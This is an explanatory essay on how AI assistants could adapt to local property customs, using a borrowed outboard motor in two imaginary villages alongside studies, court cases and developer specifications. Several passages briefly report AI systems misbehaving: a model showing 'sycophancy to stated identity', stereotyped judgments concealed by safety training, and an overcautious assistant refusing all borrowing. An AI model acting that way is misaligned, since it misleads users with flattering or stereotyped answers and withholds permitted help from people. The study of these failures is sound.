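Each model would answer the questions first with no place named, then with the country named, and then with a short account of local customs written by members of the community. If only the account improved its answers, the model could apply the norm once it was described but couldn't supply it unaided. The model should also estimate how many people out of 100 would give each answer, which would distinguish cases where people agree that ownership is shared from cases where they disagree about who the owner is. Researchers should collect the models' answers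 before publishing the human ones, so that no model could have been trained on the results.

Finally, Xiao and colleagues point out that a model's stated judgments may not guide what it does. To test this, the same models could run a simulated shed where a cousin comes to the door and asks for the motor while the owner is away but reachable by phone. The researchers would record whether each model hands over the motor, refuses or calls the owner, and compare that with its earlier answers.

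## Fitting a property model to local norms

To work in both imaginary villages, a single assistant has to treat a cousin's borrowing as wrong in the first and unremarkable in the second. Developers have five common ways to adapt a model to a place.

| Method | What goes in | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the place | A country or community in the prompt | Answers, for as long as the prompt lasts |
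| Retrieving local rules | Written descriptions of customs, looked up for each question | Answers to that question |
| Training on local judgments | Many people's answers or ratings | The model's weights |
| Learning from correction | People's reactions to what the system did | A stored memory or set of rules |
| Asking | A reply from the owner or someone else with a claim | The estimate for that thing and that person |

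### Naming the place

The easiest method is to name the country in the prompt. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tried this on eight models with a 24-question survey and compared the answers with national scores on six cultural dimensions. They first named no country, then named each of six countries. Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the national scores overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance, for example, fell from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country's scores for five of the six countries. When the prompt named France, all eight models' answers were closer to the United States' scores than to France's.

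*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) is a little more favourable. A hand-written country prompt reduced cultural distance in every model tested, but software-optimised prompts gave mixed results. Both studies concern broad values, and a model can be close to a country's average on those and still give wrong answers about when a cousin may take a motor.

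Prompting a model with a country can also exaggerate the differences between societies. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four models simulate 300 survey respondents per country, and measured how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average across countries. When the prompt gave only a country, the divergence among simulated countries was 184% to 501% of the divergence among real ones. Adding a detailed personal profile reduced it to 14% to 59%.

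This seems to contradict Eriksson and colleagues, whose models made societies look too similar when given only a country, but Eriksson's team asked for a society's average rating, while Chae and colleagues simulated individuals. If 300 simulated Kenyans nearly all give the same answer, even a small difference from the typical Indian answer will leave hardly any overlap between the two countries. The flattening may also come partly from the profiles, which the researchers drew from a list of traits without regard to country. A developer can't correct the cultural differences a model produces by multiplying them by a fixed number, because the model overstates them with some prompts and understates them with others.

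### Retrieving local rules

A prompt that names Fiji relies on whatever the model already associates with Fiji. Retrieval adds text from a database or the web. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested both sources on small models that are now old. Web search improved Gemini's scores on the NormAd etiquette stories and raised its accuracy on everyday questions about Ethiopia from 60% to 74%. Web search also made the model more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype when it should have answered that it was unsure.

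The database, which the researchers compiled from four collections, helped less. It often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. That would be a serious problem for a system learning about property, because an accurate account of kerekere might not mention what a treasurer should do when relatives ask for the cash box. When people from ten countries rated stories that Gemini wrote, neither kind of retrieval made the stories seem better informed about the raters' cultures.

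Another approach is to have a model write out the relevant norm. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state which norms apply to a situation and passed its output to a second, smaller model that answered the user. The training examples came from 610 norms, most of which appeared in three kinds of scene: before anyone acts, after someone follows the norm, and after someone breaks it. The researchers counted how many answers to 483 cultural questions included at least one norm from a reference list.

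| Help given to the answering model | Answers that included a reference norm |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Norms retrieved from the training examples | 49–51% |
| Norms written by the larger model before training | 73% |
| Norms written by the larger model after training | 77% |

Most of the improvement came before any training. In a smaller check by human raters, a model given three examples but not trained to write norms did about as well as the trained one. So having a capable model state the norm before any model answers the question seems to be the useful step. The retrieval result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a store built from 610 norms may not have contained the ones these questions needed.

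Stating the norm also lets a user see and dispute it. But if the norm is wrong, the error carries over into the answer, and NORMCRAFT's output includes no measure of confidence.

### Training on local judgments

Developers can also train a model on answers from the people it will serve. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six models of modest size, using World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Training brought the models' answers closer to those of the people they were imitating, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the answers became much more alike across countries. Real people's answers scored 37.9 for diversity across countries, while the models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

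The way researchers score such models helps to explain how both things can happen. Suppose 60% of a village would lend the motor and 40% would refuse. A model that answers "lend" 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen villager with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

A model that always answers "lend" agrees with probability 0.60. It scores better even though it never gives the minority's answer. The trained models chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

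The judgments that developers collect can also be too narrow. People usually choose between answers written by a model, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, found that these answers are too similar to reveal how much people's preferences vary. If both answers tell a Fijian woman that she may refuse her cousin, her choice between them can't show that she disagrees with both. Hiring more Fijian raters wouldn't solve this unless the answers changed too.

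### Learning from correction

A system can instead start with a poor guess and improve as people react. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) simulated a small model trying to get something from a character who follows the norms of China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia. Nobody explains the norms, but the character is not supposed to grant the request if the small model breaks one. After each conversation, a judge model gives a score of −1, 0 or 1. In the most successful version, the small model then writes down the norms it thinks applied and looks them up next time.

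All six models improved modestly with this memory. The best, Gemma4-E4B, rose from an average of 0.13 to 0.34, while the smallest Llama rose only from −0.18 to −0.06. Most of the gain came by the second encounter. In a small test with invented norms, such as showing respect to children in all situations, Gemma4-E4B rose from −0.42 to −0.03. That is encouraging, because those norms could not have been in its training data.

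Models that inferred a norm correctly did not always follow it. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger and smaller models inferred norms about equally close to the true ones, but the larger Gemma model behaved better. The simulation also provided unusually helpful feedback by scoring every conversation. A real owner who resents having something taken may keep quiet, and a memory built from such encounters would show no problem.

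### Asking the people concerned

Asking the owner can settle cases that no amount of general information about the village would. COIN, the household robot system described earlier, got most of its accuracy from asking questions, but it asked only who owned each thing. A robot that also asked who may borrow each thing, and when, would soon become tiresome.

One owner's reply is also weak evidence about other people's property, because Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least about norms in their own country.

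### How much to believe local people

After the assistant asks a few people in the village, it must decide how much weight to give their answers relative to its assumptions about people in general. Statisticians use hierarchical models to calculate this weight precisely when they have a little data about each of many groups.

Let *θ* be a society's average view on one question, such as how acceptable it is to refuse a cousin an idle motor, from −2.5 (extremely unacceptable) to 2.5 (extremely acceptable). The model treats each society's *θ* as a draw from a bell curve around a global mean *μ*, with standard deviation *τ*. Individuals' answers vary around *θ* with standard deviation *σ*, so the average *ȳ* of *n* local answers has variance *σ*²/*n*. The best estimate is then

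estimate of θ = w × ȳ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Local evidence gets more weight when more people have answered, when they agree with one another, and when societies differ a lot.

In an illustrative case, the global mean is 1, so people in most places think the owner may refuse. Four villagers give answers that average −1. If *σ* is 1, then *σ*²/*n* is 0.25. The table shows the results when the true *τ* is 1 but the learner uses a different value. The last column gives the learner's expected squared error across many societies, which is *w*²*σ*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*τ*² with the true *τ*.

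| Believed *τ* | Weight on the villagers | Estimate for this village | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.88 | 0.22 |

The learner with an estimate of 0.49 still reaches no clear conclusion, although the four villagers in its data find refusal unacceptable on average. It gives local answers too little weight because it underestimates how much societies differ. It would need answers from 17 people to give their average the weight that an average of four should get.

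Overestimating *τ* does much less damage here. With only one villager, the two mistakes would do about equal damage, and with less informative evidence, overestimating would be worse. So a developer who is unsure of *τ* and can ask several people should lean towards a high value.

The 0.49 figure is GPT-5's compression in the 90-society study, which covered everyday behaviour, not property. Eriksson and colleagues did not test whether models discount local testimony. Compression isn't always a mistake, since a model that can't tell societies apart should give similar estimates for all of them. But it is a mistake to treat the spread of a model's estimates as a measure of how much societies differ, because measuring that requires data from people.

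A system also needs a separate value of *τ* for each question. In each of the seven groups that Rochat and colleagues studied, most five-year-olds gave a toy to its maker, so *τ* may be small for that rule. It is probably much larger for the question of whether an owner may refuse a relative's request. With a single value for all property norms, a system would revise the first rule too readily and the second too slowly.

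Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend this kind of pooling for groups with few respondents, as long as researchers state their assumptions. One assumption is that the answers are independent. The answers of four brothers who have all argued with the same cousin are not independent, and should be counted as closer to one response than to four.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

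Even a perfect estimate of the village's average view would not show how much the villagers disagree. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that represent or adapt to people's differing views rather than one average view. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguish three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024).

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable.) It would answer the question of whether the cousin may take the motor by explaining that some villagers think he may while the motor is idle and others think he must ask. A steerable model answers from a requested perspective, such as that of an owner who always wants to be asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population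 does. If 70% of villagers would lend the motor, it answers "lend" 70% of the time.

Showing several views is useful when a person wants advice, but it needs a long answer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Matching a distribution is useful for simulating a survey. Steering is useful when a person wants the system to reflect their own outlook. But it is easy to think steering has worked when it has not, since a model can change its answers a lot when asked without moving closer to the people it is supposed to represent, as happened with France.

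An agent at the shed door can describe both views to the cousin, but it must either hand over the motor or refuse. If it matched the distribution of views, it would refuse three cousins in ten at random, which nobody in the village thinks is right. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that such randomness is unwelcome when a system's behaviour needs tight control. Always following the majority is more predictable, but it overrides every owner who holds the minority view.

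So steering suits this agent best, if it adopts the actual owner's perspective. The distribution still helps it decide when to ask. If 98 owners in 100 would lend an idle motor, the agent can reasonably lend it and tell the owner, but if only 70 would, it should phone him first.

### When nationality stands in for a person

Developers often steer a model by nationality because a user's country is easy to find out. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audits three models and finds that the country a user claimed was the strongest cultural signal for all of them. One model followed the stated country whatever language the user wrote in, which the paper calls "sycophancy to stated identity".

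Safety training may hide stereotypes without removing them. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) found that the norms GPT-4 wrote for different countries were generic and fairly free of stereotypes. But when asked whether people from a certain country would agree with a norm, it gave stereotyped answers.

In the illustrative village, the average view was that refusing a cousin is unacceptable. But if the true average is −1 and individuals' views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of villagers think refusal is acceptable. An assistant that lends out every motor based on the average will wrong roughly one owner in six. It will do worse with someone who grew up in the village and now lives in Sydney, where his neighbours are different and his own views may be too.

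Giving a model more personal detail doesn't reliably improve its estimates. When Borah and colleagues told models a participant's country, age and gender, Qwen got better at estimating how often people put preference before custom, but DeepSeek got worse. As a check, Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ. If a model gives different answers for Fijians and Americans on those questions, the difference is spurious.

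A model given no country tends to answer as it would for the United States, so ignoring nationality would give the Fijian owner a guess based on Americans. A better way to address the worry about stereotyping is to use the local norm as a default until the owner says what he wants. In the hierarchical model, a clear instruction from the owner about his own motor is evidence of his wishes with almost no error, so it should almost entirely replace the village average.

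For this to work, the owner has to know about the default. Otherwise he can't object until a relative has taken the motor. During setup, the assistant could tell him that it will let close family borrow idle tools unless he prefers otherwise, and ask him in private whether he does. The *NORMCRAFT* paper similarly recommends that users be able to explain their circumstances, contest a norm and decline advice based on it.

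The default should also depend on how easily the assistant could undo a mistake. Mistakenly lending a motor for an afternoon is bad, but mistakenly giving away the last of the fuel before a fishing trip is worse, so the assistant should need stronger evidence to give away the fuel without asking.

An owner can settle only the matters he has the right to decide. For example, a man who stores a motor for the whole family can tell the assistant whose turn it is to use it, but he can't cancel his cousin's right to a turn.

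## Whose norms an agent should follow when they conflict

An assistant that knows every local norm may still have to choose between them. The man with the outboard motor may have grown up in the first village, where an owner can refuse any use, but keep the motor in the second, where a cousin can borrow it while it is idle. His daughter may have set up the assistant from a city where people rent motors and never lend them. The assistant could follow the norms of its user, of the person holding the property, or of the community where the property is kept. It could also follow the law of that place or a minimum standard set by its developer.

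### Five candidates

The simplest policy is to follow the user, the person who instructs the assistant. The user knows what the task is for and is usually responsible for the result, and an assistant that kept overruling people on questions of custom would be of little use to them. But if the cousin is the user and tells his assistant to unlock the shed because relatives share everything, its duty to help him doesn't give him a right to the motor. And if the holder and the cousin each have an assistant, telling both assistants to follow their users doesn't resolve the dispute.

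The holder's wishes should count for a great deal if he owns the motor. He has the most to lose if it comes back broken, and he knows things that no survey of the village could reveal, such as that he needs it on Thursday. But a cousin who has had the motor on a fishing trip for three days is also its holder, and people can hold things as borrowers, keepers or thieves.

If ownership is a socially recognised relation, the people who recognise it have a good claim to decide what it involves. They will also have to live with each other after the assistant has done its work. This argument is weaker when applied to someone who never joined the community. Suppose a nurse posted to the second village from the capital finds that her neighbours treat her idle bicycle as available. She hasn't agreed to that rule, and she may leave before she benefits from it.

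Local law applies to both the nurse and her neighbours. Anyone can look it up, and whoever loses a dispute can appeal. But the law can be a poor guide to what people accept. For example, an assistant that enforced Fiji's legal limit on kerekere would accuse most of a village of wrongdoing.

Finally, a developer's minimum protects people who have no say in the conversation, and it still works when the assistant has misjudged where it is. But it is hard to decide what the minimum should include. Even a rule that sounds neutral, such as "Never help anyone take an owner's property without permission", would make the assistant treat ordinary borrowing in the second village as theft. A company would also be imposing that rule on people in nearly every country, few of whom helped write it.

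### How courts choose between property systems

Judges face the same problem when people in different countries claim the same property. Under their main rule, *lex situs*, they decide who owns a thing after a sale or gift by applying the law of the place where it was at the time.

The English case *Winkworth v Christie* (1980) concerned art stolen from William Winkworth in England. Someone took it to Italy and sold it to an Italian buyer, who later sent it to London for auction. Under English law, a buyer generally gets no title from a thief, but Italian law protects buyers who act in good faith. The judge held that Italian law applied because the art was in Italy when the buyer bought it.

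This rule can be hard on the original owner, but it is practical for buyers, who can usually find out where a thing is but may have no way of knowing where all its past owners came from and which rules they lived by.

Courts that rely on the law of the place where property is located make exceptions when that law falls below their own minimum standards. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it took ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft and issued a decree transferring them to Iraqi Airways. The aircraft were in Iraq, so Iraqi law would normally have decided who owned them. In 2002, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to recognise the decree because it was a gross breach of international law.

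The rule suits land best, because land doesn't move. Goods on a lorry may pass through several legal systems in a day, and the buyer and seller may not know which country the goods are in at the time of sale. The judge in *Winkworth* accepted that goods in transit might need different treatment.

Deciding which law applies is even harder for digital assets. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), an English judge thought it arguable that a bitcoin is located where its owner is domiciled. This is circular when ownership is in dispute, because the court would need to know who the owner is to find the law that identifies the owner. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, published principles in 2023 that would let a digital asset, or the system it runs on, specify the governing law. This avoids the circularity but lets whoever designs the system choose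 the law.

Each country's copyright law governs copying within its borders. George Orwell died in 1950, and his copyrights expired in Britain at the end of 2020. In the United States, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* stays in copyright until the end of 2044. An assistant could therefore print the novel for a user in London without anyone's permission, but not for a user in New York. Location also matters for training AI. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England, it dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

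The location rule can also require an agent to follow custom. South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, subject to the constitution itself, and Australian courts recognised the Meriam people's title to their islands. But location isn't always enough to determine which rules apply. In India, inheritance rules depend partly on the religion of the person who died, so neighbours can inherit under different laws.

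Courts also divide a dispute into parts. Under the European Union's rules, the law of the country where damage occurs normally governs a claim for compensation, but if both parties live in the same country, that country's law applies. The parties to a contract can usually choose its governing law. A single fishing trip could therefore raise questions about who owns the motor, who pays for damage to it, and what the cousin promised, each under a different country's law.

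An assistant could usefully copy this division, but the location rule won't help it much, because the two imaginary villages already agree on who owns the motor. They disagree about whether a cousin may borrow it, which is mostly a matter of custom, and few such disagreements reach a court.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. These documents give much more detail about whose instructions a model should follow than about whose property customs it should respect.

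Microsoft published a draft code for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code contains red lines, on matters such as cyberattacks and deception, that neither users nor operators can override. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on a model. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the code ranks first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. This ranking doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual obligations.

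Under this ranking, if the company that sells the shed's smart lock has a policy against opening it for visitors, that policy oddly outranks the owner's wish to let his relatives come and go. The draft also gives no authority by default to web pages or messages from other AI systems. So if the cousin's assistant told the holder's assistant that relatives may borrow the motor, the holder's assistant could treat this as a claim to check, but not as permission. Microsoft doesn't yet train its models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version from 2027.

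In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes to a model's behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, including those made "due to local laws", especially if the changes could affect fundamental human rights. A country's law may therefore change what the model does, but the commitment doesn't mention local custom. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". This could give communities a say, but it is an aim and not a procedure.

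Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* distinguishes Anthropic, operators and users, whose instructions its model Claude should act on, from everyone else. Claude should be honest with and considerate towards other people, but it doesn't represent their interests. If the user held the property, a cousin who came to the door to ask for it could expect Claude to answer truthfully but not to take orders. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse, and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

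None of these rankings includes a village or an owner who isn't using the assistant. Rules against causing harm or breaking the law give them some protection. But the two villages disagree about whether it harms the holder to let his cousin take an idle motor.

### The case for local standards

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that developers should stop looking for one set of values to build into AI. They doubt what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. Their reason is that many disagreements persist even among educated people who have had plenty of time to think. They then ask how one would design AI without this assumption.

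Their answer starts from how societies already keep the peace among groups with incompatible values, through courts, conventions and habits of compromise. Their examples include property systems, from village elders who manage communal land to international agreements on intellectual property. In their view, an AI system that ignores these arrangements behaves inappropriately for its setting, even if it follows some general principle perfectly. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), develops the underlying account of how people judge what is appropriate.

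Leibo and colleagues borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick morality, the detailed code of a particular community, and thin morality, the few principles that might hold everywhere. They doubt that people can reliably tell the two apart within their own community, because breaking a local rule can bring the same punishment as breaking one that cooperation depends on. A programmer from the first village might regard "ask before you take" as basic decency and put it in the developer's minimum.

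One proposal sets out four design principles. AI systems should have detailed information about their setting and keep learning from approval and disapproval. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, and authority over all this should be spread among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The company that provides the underlying model would still maintain basic safety limits, while others adapted the model to particular places.

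The alternative, they argue, is a system that treats every setting like the least forgiving one. For property, this would mean an assistant that refuses all borrowing because someone somewhere would object. That would be safe in the first village but would regularly offend people in the second.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the first principle has a drawback. To determine who may borrow the motor, an assistant might need a record of who is related to whom, who has quarrelled and who owes what, and the villagers may not want a foreign company to have it. Leibo and colleagues suggest technical protections, such as processing the data on the device.

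I find the proposal most convincing when everyone affected belongs to the same community.

Local standards give less guidance when people from different communities use the same shed, because each person can appeal to a different one. Leibo and colleagues would leave such conflicts to courts, negotiation and compromise, but when the cousin is waiting at the door, an assistant must act before any of those can start.

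### When custom favours the strong

Following local custom also means following whoever has the most influence over it. South African courts used to apply a customary rule under which a man's nearest male relative inherited his property. When Nonkululeko Bhe's partner died, leaving two young daughters, his father claimed the family's home and planned to sell it to pay for the funeral. In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), the Constitutional Court struck down the rule because it discriminated unfairly against women and against children other than the eldest son.

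The US Supreme Court went the other way in a comparable dispute in 1978. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez had married an outsider, so her children couldn't inherit her home or her rights in the communal land. The Court held that federal courts had no power to hear her claim against the Pueblo, since such suits would undermine the Pueblo's self-government.

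Leibo and colleagues respond to the charge of relativism by arguing that people can rigorously study how societies manage conflict, even if the content of norms varies. This is a fair reply to someone who worries that any norm is acceptable, but it doesn't answer Martinez. An arrangement can keep the peace for generations because the people it disadvantages can't challenge it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that order sometimes rests on coercion, or on "powerful stakeholders upholding a system they benefit from".

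Their third principle could make this worse, because if a widow is afraid to object when her brother-in-law takes her late husband's boat, the system has no disapproval to learn from.

Overriding custom is also risky, because outsiders often misunderstand it. The court in *Bhe* distinguished the official version of customary law, found in statutes and old judgments, from the living version that people follow. The official version had become fixed under colonial and apartheid governments, while practice had continued to change. An assistant that looks up a custom in written sources is likely to find the official version, and could enforce a rule against a widow even though her neighbours no longer follow it.

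It therefore matters who loses by a custom and whether they had any say in it. A man obliged by custom to lend a motor for an afternoon loses little and can expect to borrow something himself one day. A widow whose home is taken under a custom loses far more and may never get anything in return. If her brother-in-law asks an assistant to draw up the transfer, it should not treat the custom as her consent, and if she asks, it should tell her what the law entitles her to. Here a minimum standard set by the developer overrides the community's custom, and the community may resent it. But the family can still take the matter to its elders or a court, whereas the widow may be unable to undo a completed transfer.

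### The motor in two countries

Suppose the two villages are in different countries. The motor's owner lives in the second village. His daughter, who works in the other country, pays for the assistant that controls the shed's lock. She has told it to let nobody take anything, but when she installed it, her father told it that close family may borrow idle tools. He is out on a friend's boat until evening, and the cousin is at the door.

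| Candidate | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| The user (the daughter) | Refuse |
| The holder (her father) | Lend |
| The community where the motor lies | Lend |
| The law of that place | Lend, because the owner has given permission |
| The developer's minimum | Either, as long as it deceives nobody |

The assistant should lend the motor and tell both father and daughter. The daughter's control of the software gives her no rights over her father's tools, just as paying for someone's phone doesn't entitle you to give away their coat. If the product can take orders only from her, the assistant should tell the cousin that it can't open the shed, and then try to reach her father. It shouldn't tell the cousin that he has no right to the motor.

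Now suppose the motor is in the first village, where its owner lives, and the cousin is visiting from the second. The owner has left no instructions. The cousin is used to borrowing idle motors, but the owner lives where people ask first and relies on that, so the assistant should ask the owner. It has no reason to treat the cousin as a thief for assuming he could take the motor.

Location is a weaker guide if both men come from the second village and have brought the motor across the strait to fish for a few days. They share a norm, and neither has reason to expect the other to switch to the local one on landing. The European rule that applies the law of the parties' shared country instead of the law of the place has a similar rationale.

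These cases suggest that an assistant should follow different candidates on different questions. Local law, including any custom it recognises, is the best starting point for working out who has which rights. The person who has a right decides how to use it, and the community's norm applies where that person hasn't said what they want. The user directs the assistant, but can't give away what belongs to someone else. The developer's minimum rules out a few actions regardless of the other candidates.

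This arrangement still leaves a hard case. If the owner keeps his motor in the second village and tells the assistant never to lend it, his neighbours may think he has no right to refuse. If his cousin has a recognised share in the motor, the owner can't cancel it. If his cousin has only a strong expectation, the owner may refuse and accept the consequences, though the assistant should warn him that they could be serious. Often the family is arguing about which of the two the cousin has.

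### Lending, refusing or asking

When the assistant doesn't know what the owner wants, it can compare the costs of its possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the owner would object to a loan. Lending costs *L* if he would have objected, refusing costs *R* if he wouldn't have, and asking always costs *A* in time and bother. If he replies promptly and honestly, the expected costs are

lend: *p* × *L*  refuse: (1 − *p*) × *R*  ask: *A*

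Much of *L* depends on whether the assistant can reverse the mistake. Suppose an unwanted afternoon's loan costs the owner 4 units of annoyance and wear, and losing the motor for good would cost a further 120. If there is a 5% chance that it never comes back, then

*L* = 4 + 0.05 × 120 = 10

If the cousin wants to take it across the strait, the owner is more likely to lose it. The cousin might sell it there, and if the first country protects buyers who act in good faith, the owner could lose his title as Winkworth did. With a 30% chance of permanent loss, *L* rises to 4 + 0.3 × 120 = 40.

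The table uses these invented numbers and assumes that 30% of owners would object.

| Situation | *L* | *R* | *A* | Lend | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon in the lagoon | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4.2 | **1** |
| Same, but the owner is unreachable | 10 | 6 | – | **3** | 4.2 | – |
| Trip across the strait | 40 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4.2 | **1** |
| Same, but the owner is unreachable | 40 | 6 | – | 12 | **4.2** | – |
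| Lagoon, where even a delay offends | 10 | 20 | 5 | **3** | 14 | 5 |

"Ask first" is a sensible default because asking is best in the ordinary case, but it isn't worthwhile when the answer is nearly certain. If only 2% of owners would object to an afternoon's loan, lending without asking has an expected loss of 0.2, which is less than the inconvenience of a phone call.

When the assistant can't ask, it should lend if *p* is below *R*/(*L* + *R*). That threshold is about 38% for the lagoon and 13% for the trip across the strait. Owners are probably also more likely to object to the strait trip, which strengthens the case for refusing.

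The calculation doesn't settle whose norms to follow, because someone has to choose the numbers. The daughter might set *R* close to zero, since nobody in her city takes offence at a refusal. Her father, who would have to face the cousin at church on Sunday, might set it at 20. The cousin's embarrassment also counts, although he is neither the user nor the owner. The assistant should estimate each harm from the point of view of the person who would suffer it, which again requires local knowledge.

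### When asking first fails

The owner may be unable to answer because he is at sea, ill or dead. An assistant can prepare for this by asking him in advance what he would want and who may answer for him. If it hasn't asked, it can look for a smaller step, such as lending the motor until noon rather than for three days. It shouldn't count an unanswered message as consent.

In an emergency, waiting can be the worst choice. If someone's boat is drifting towards the reef, nearly everyone would want the assistant to release the motor. The law in many places is similar. In *Vincent v Lake Erie* (1910), a Minnesota case, a crew kept their ship tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. The court thought this was prudent but made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock. An assistant could likewise release the motor, record why, and make sure that someone pays for the fuel.

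If people disagree about who owns the motor, the assistant can't settle the dispute by asking the owner, because it would first have to decide who the owner is.

Courts have a procedure for this called interpleader. Someone who holds a thing but has no claim to it can bring the rival claimants before a court, so that the court decides between them and the holder doesn't have to. An assistant could tell both sides about the dispute and refer them to a person they both accept, such as an elder. In the meantime it should avoid steps that are hard to undo, such as letting anyone sell the motor. But leaving everything as it is favours whoever has the motor now. If the dispute lasts a whole fishing season, letting the two sides use the motor in alternate weeks might be fairer than leaving it in the shed.

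In some places, asking the owner first causes problems of its own. A cousin who hears "wait while I check" in front of other people may take it as a refusal, or as a sign that the family doesn't trust him. If the cousin can hear the owner's reply, the owner may feel obliged to say yes.

Here too it is better for the assistant to ask the owner early and in private. He could set a limit, such as one day's use with no fuel included, so that the assistant can hand over the motor at once without embarrassing anyone. Or he might prefer a rule that every loan needs his approval, which would give him an excuse that relatives can't easily take personally. That excuse works only if the assistant applies the rule to every relative.
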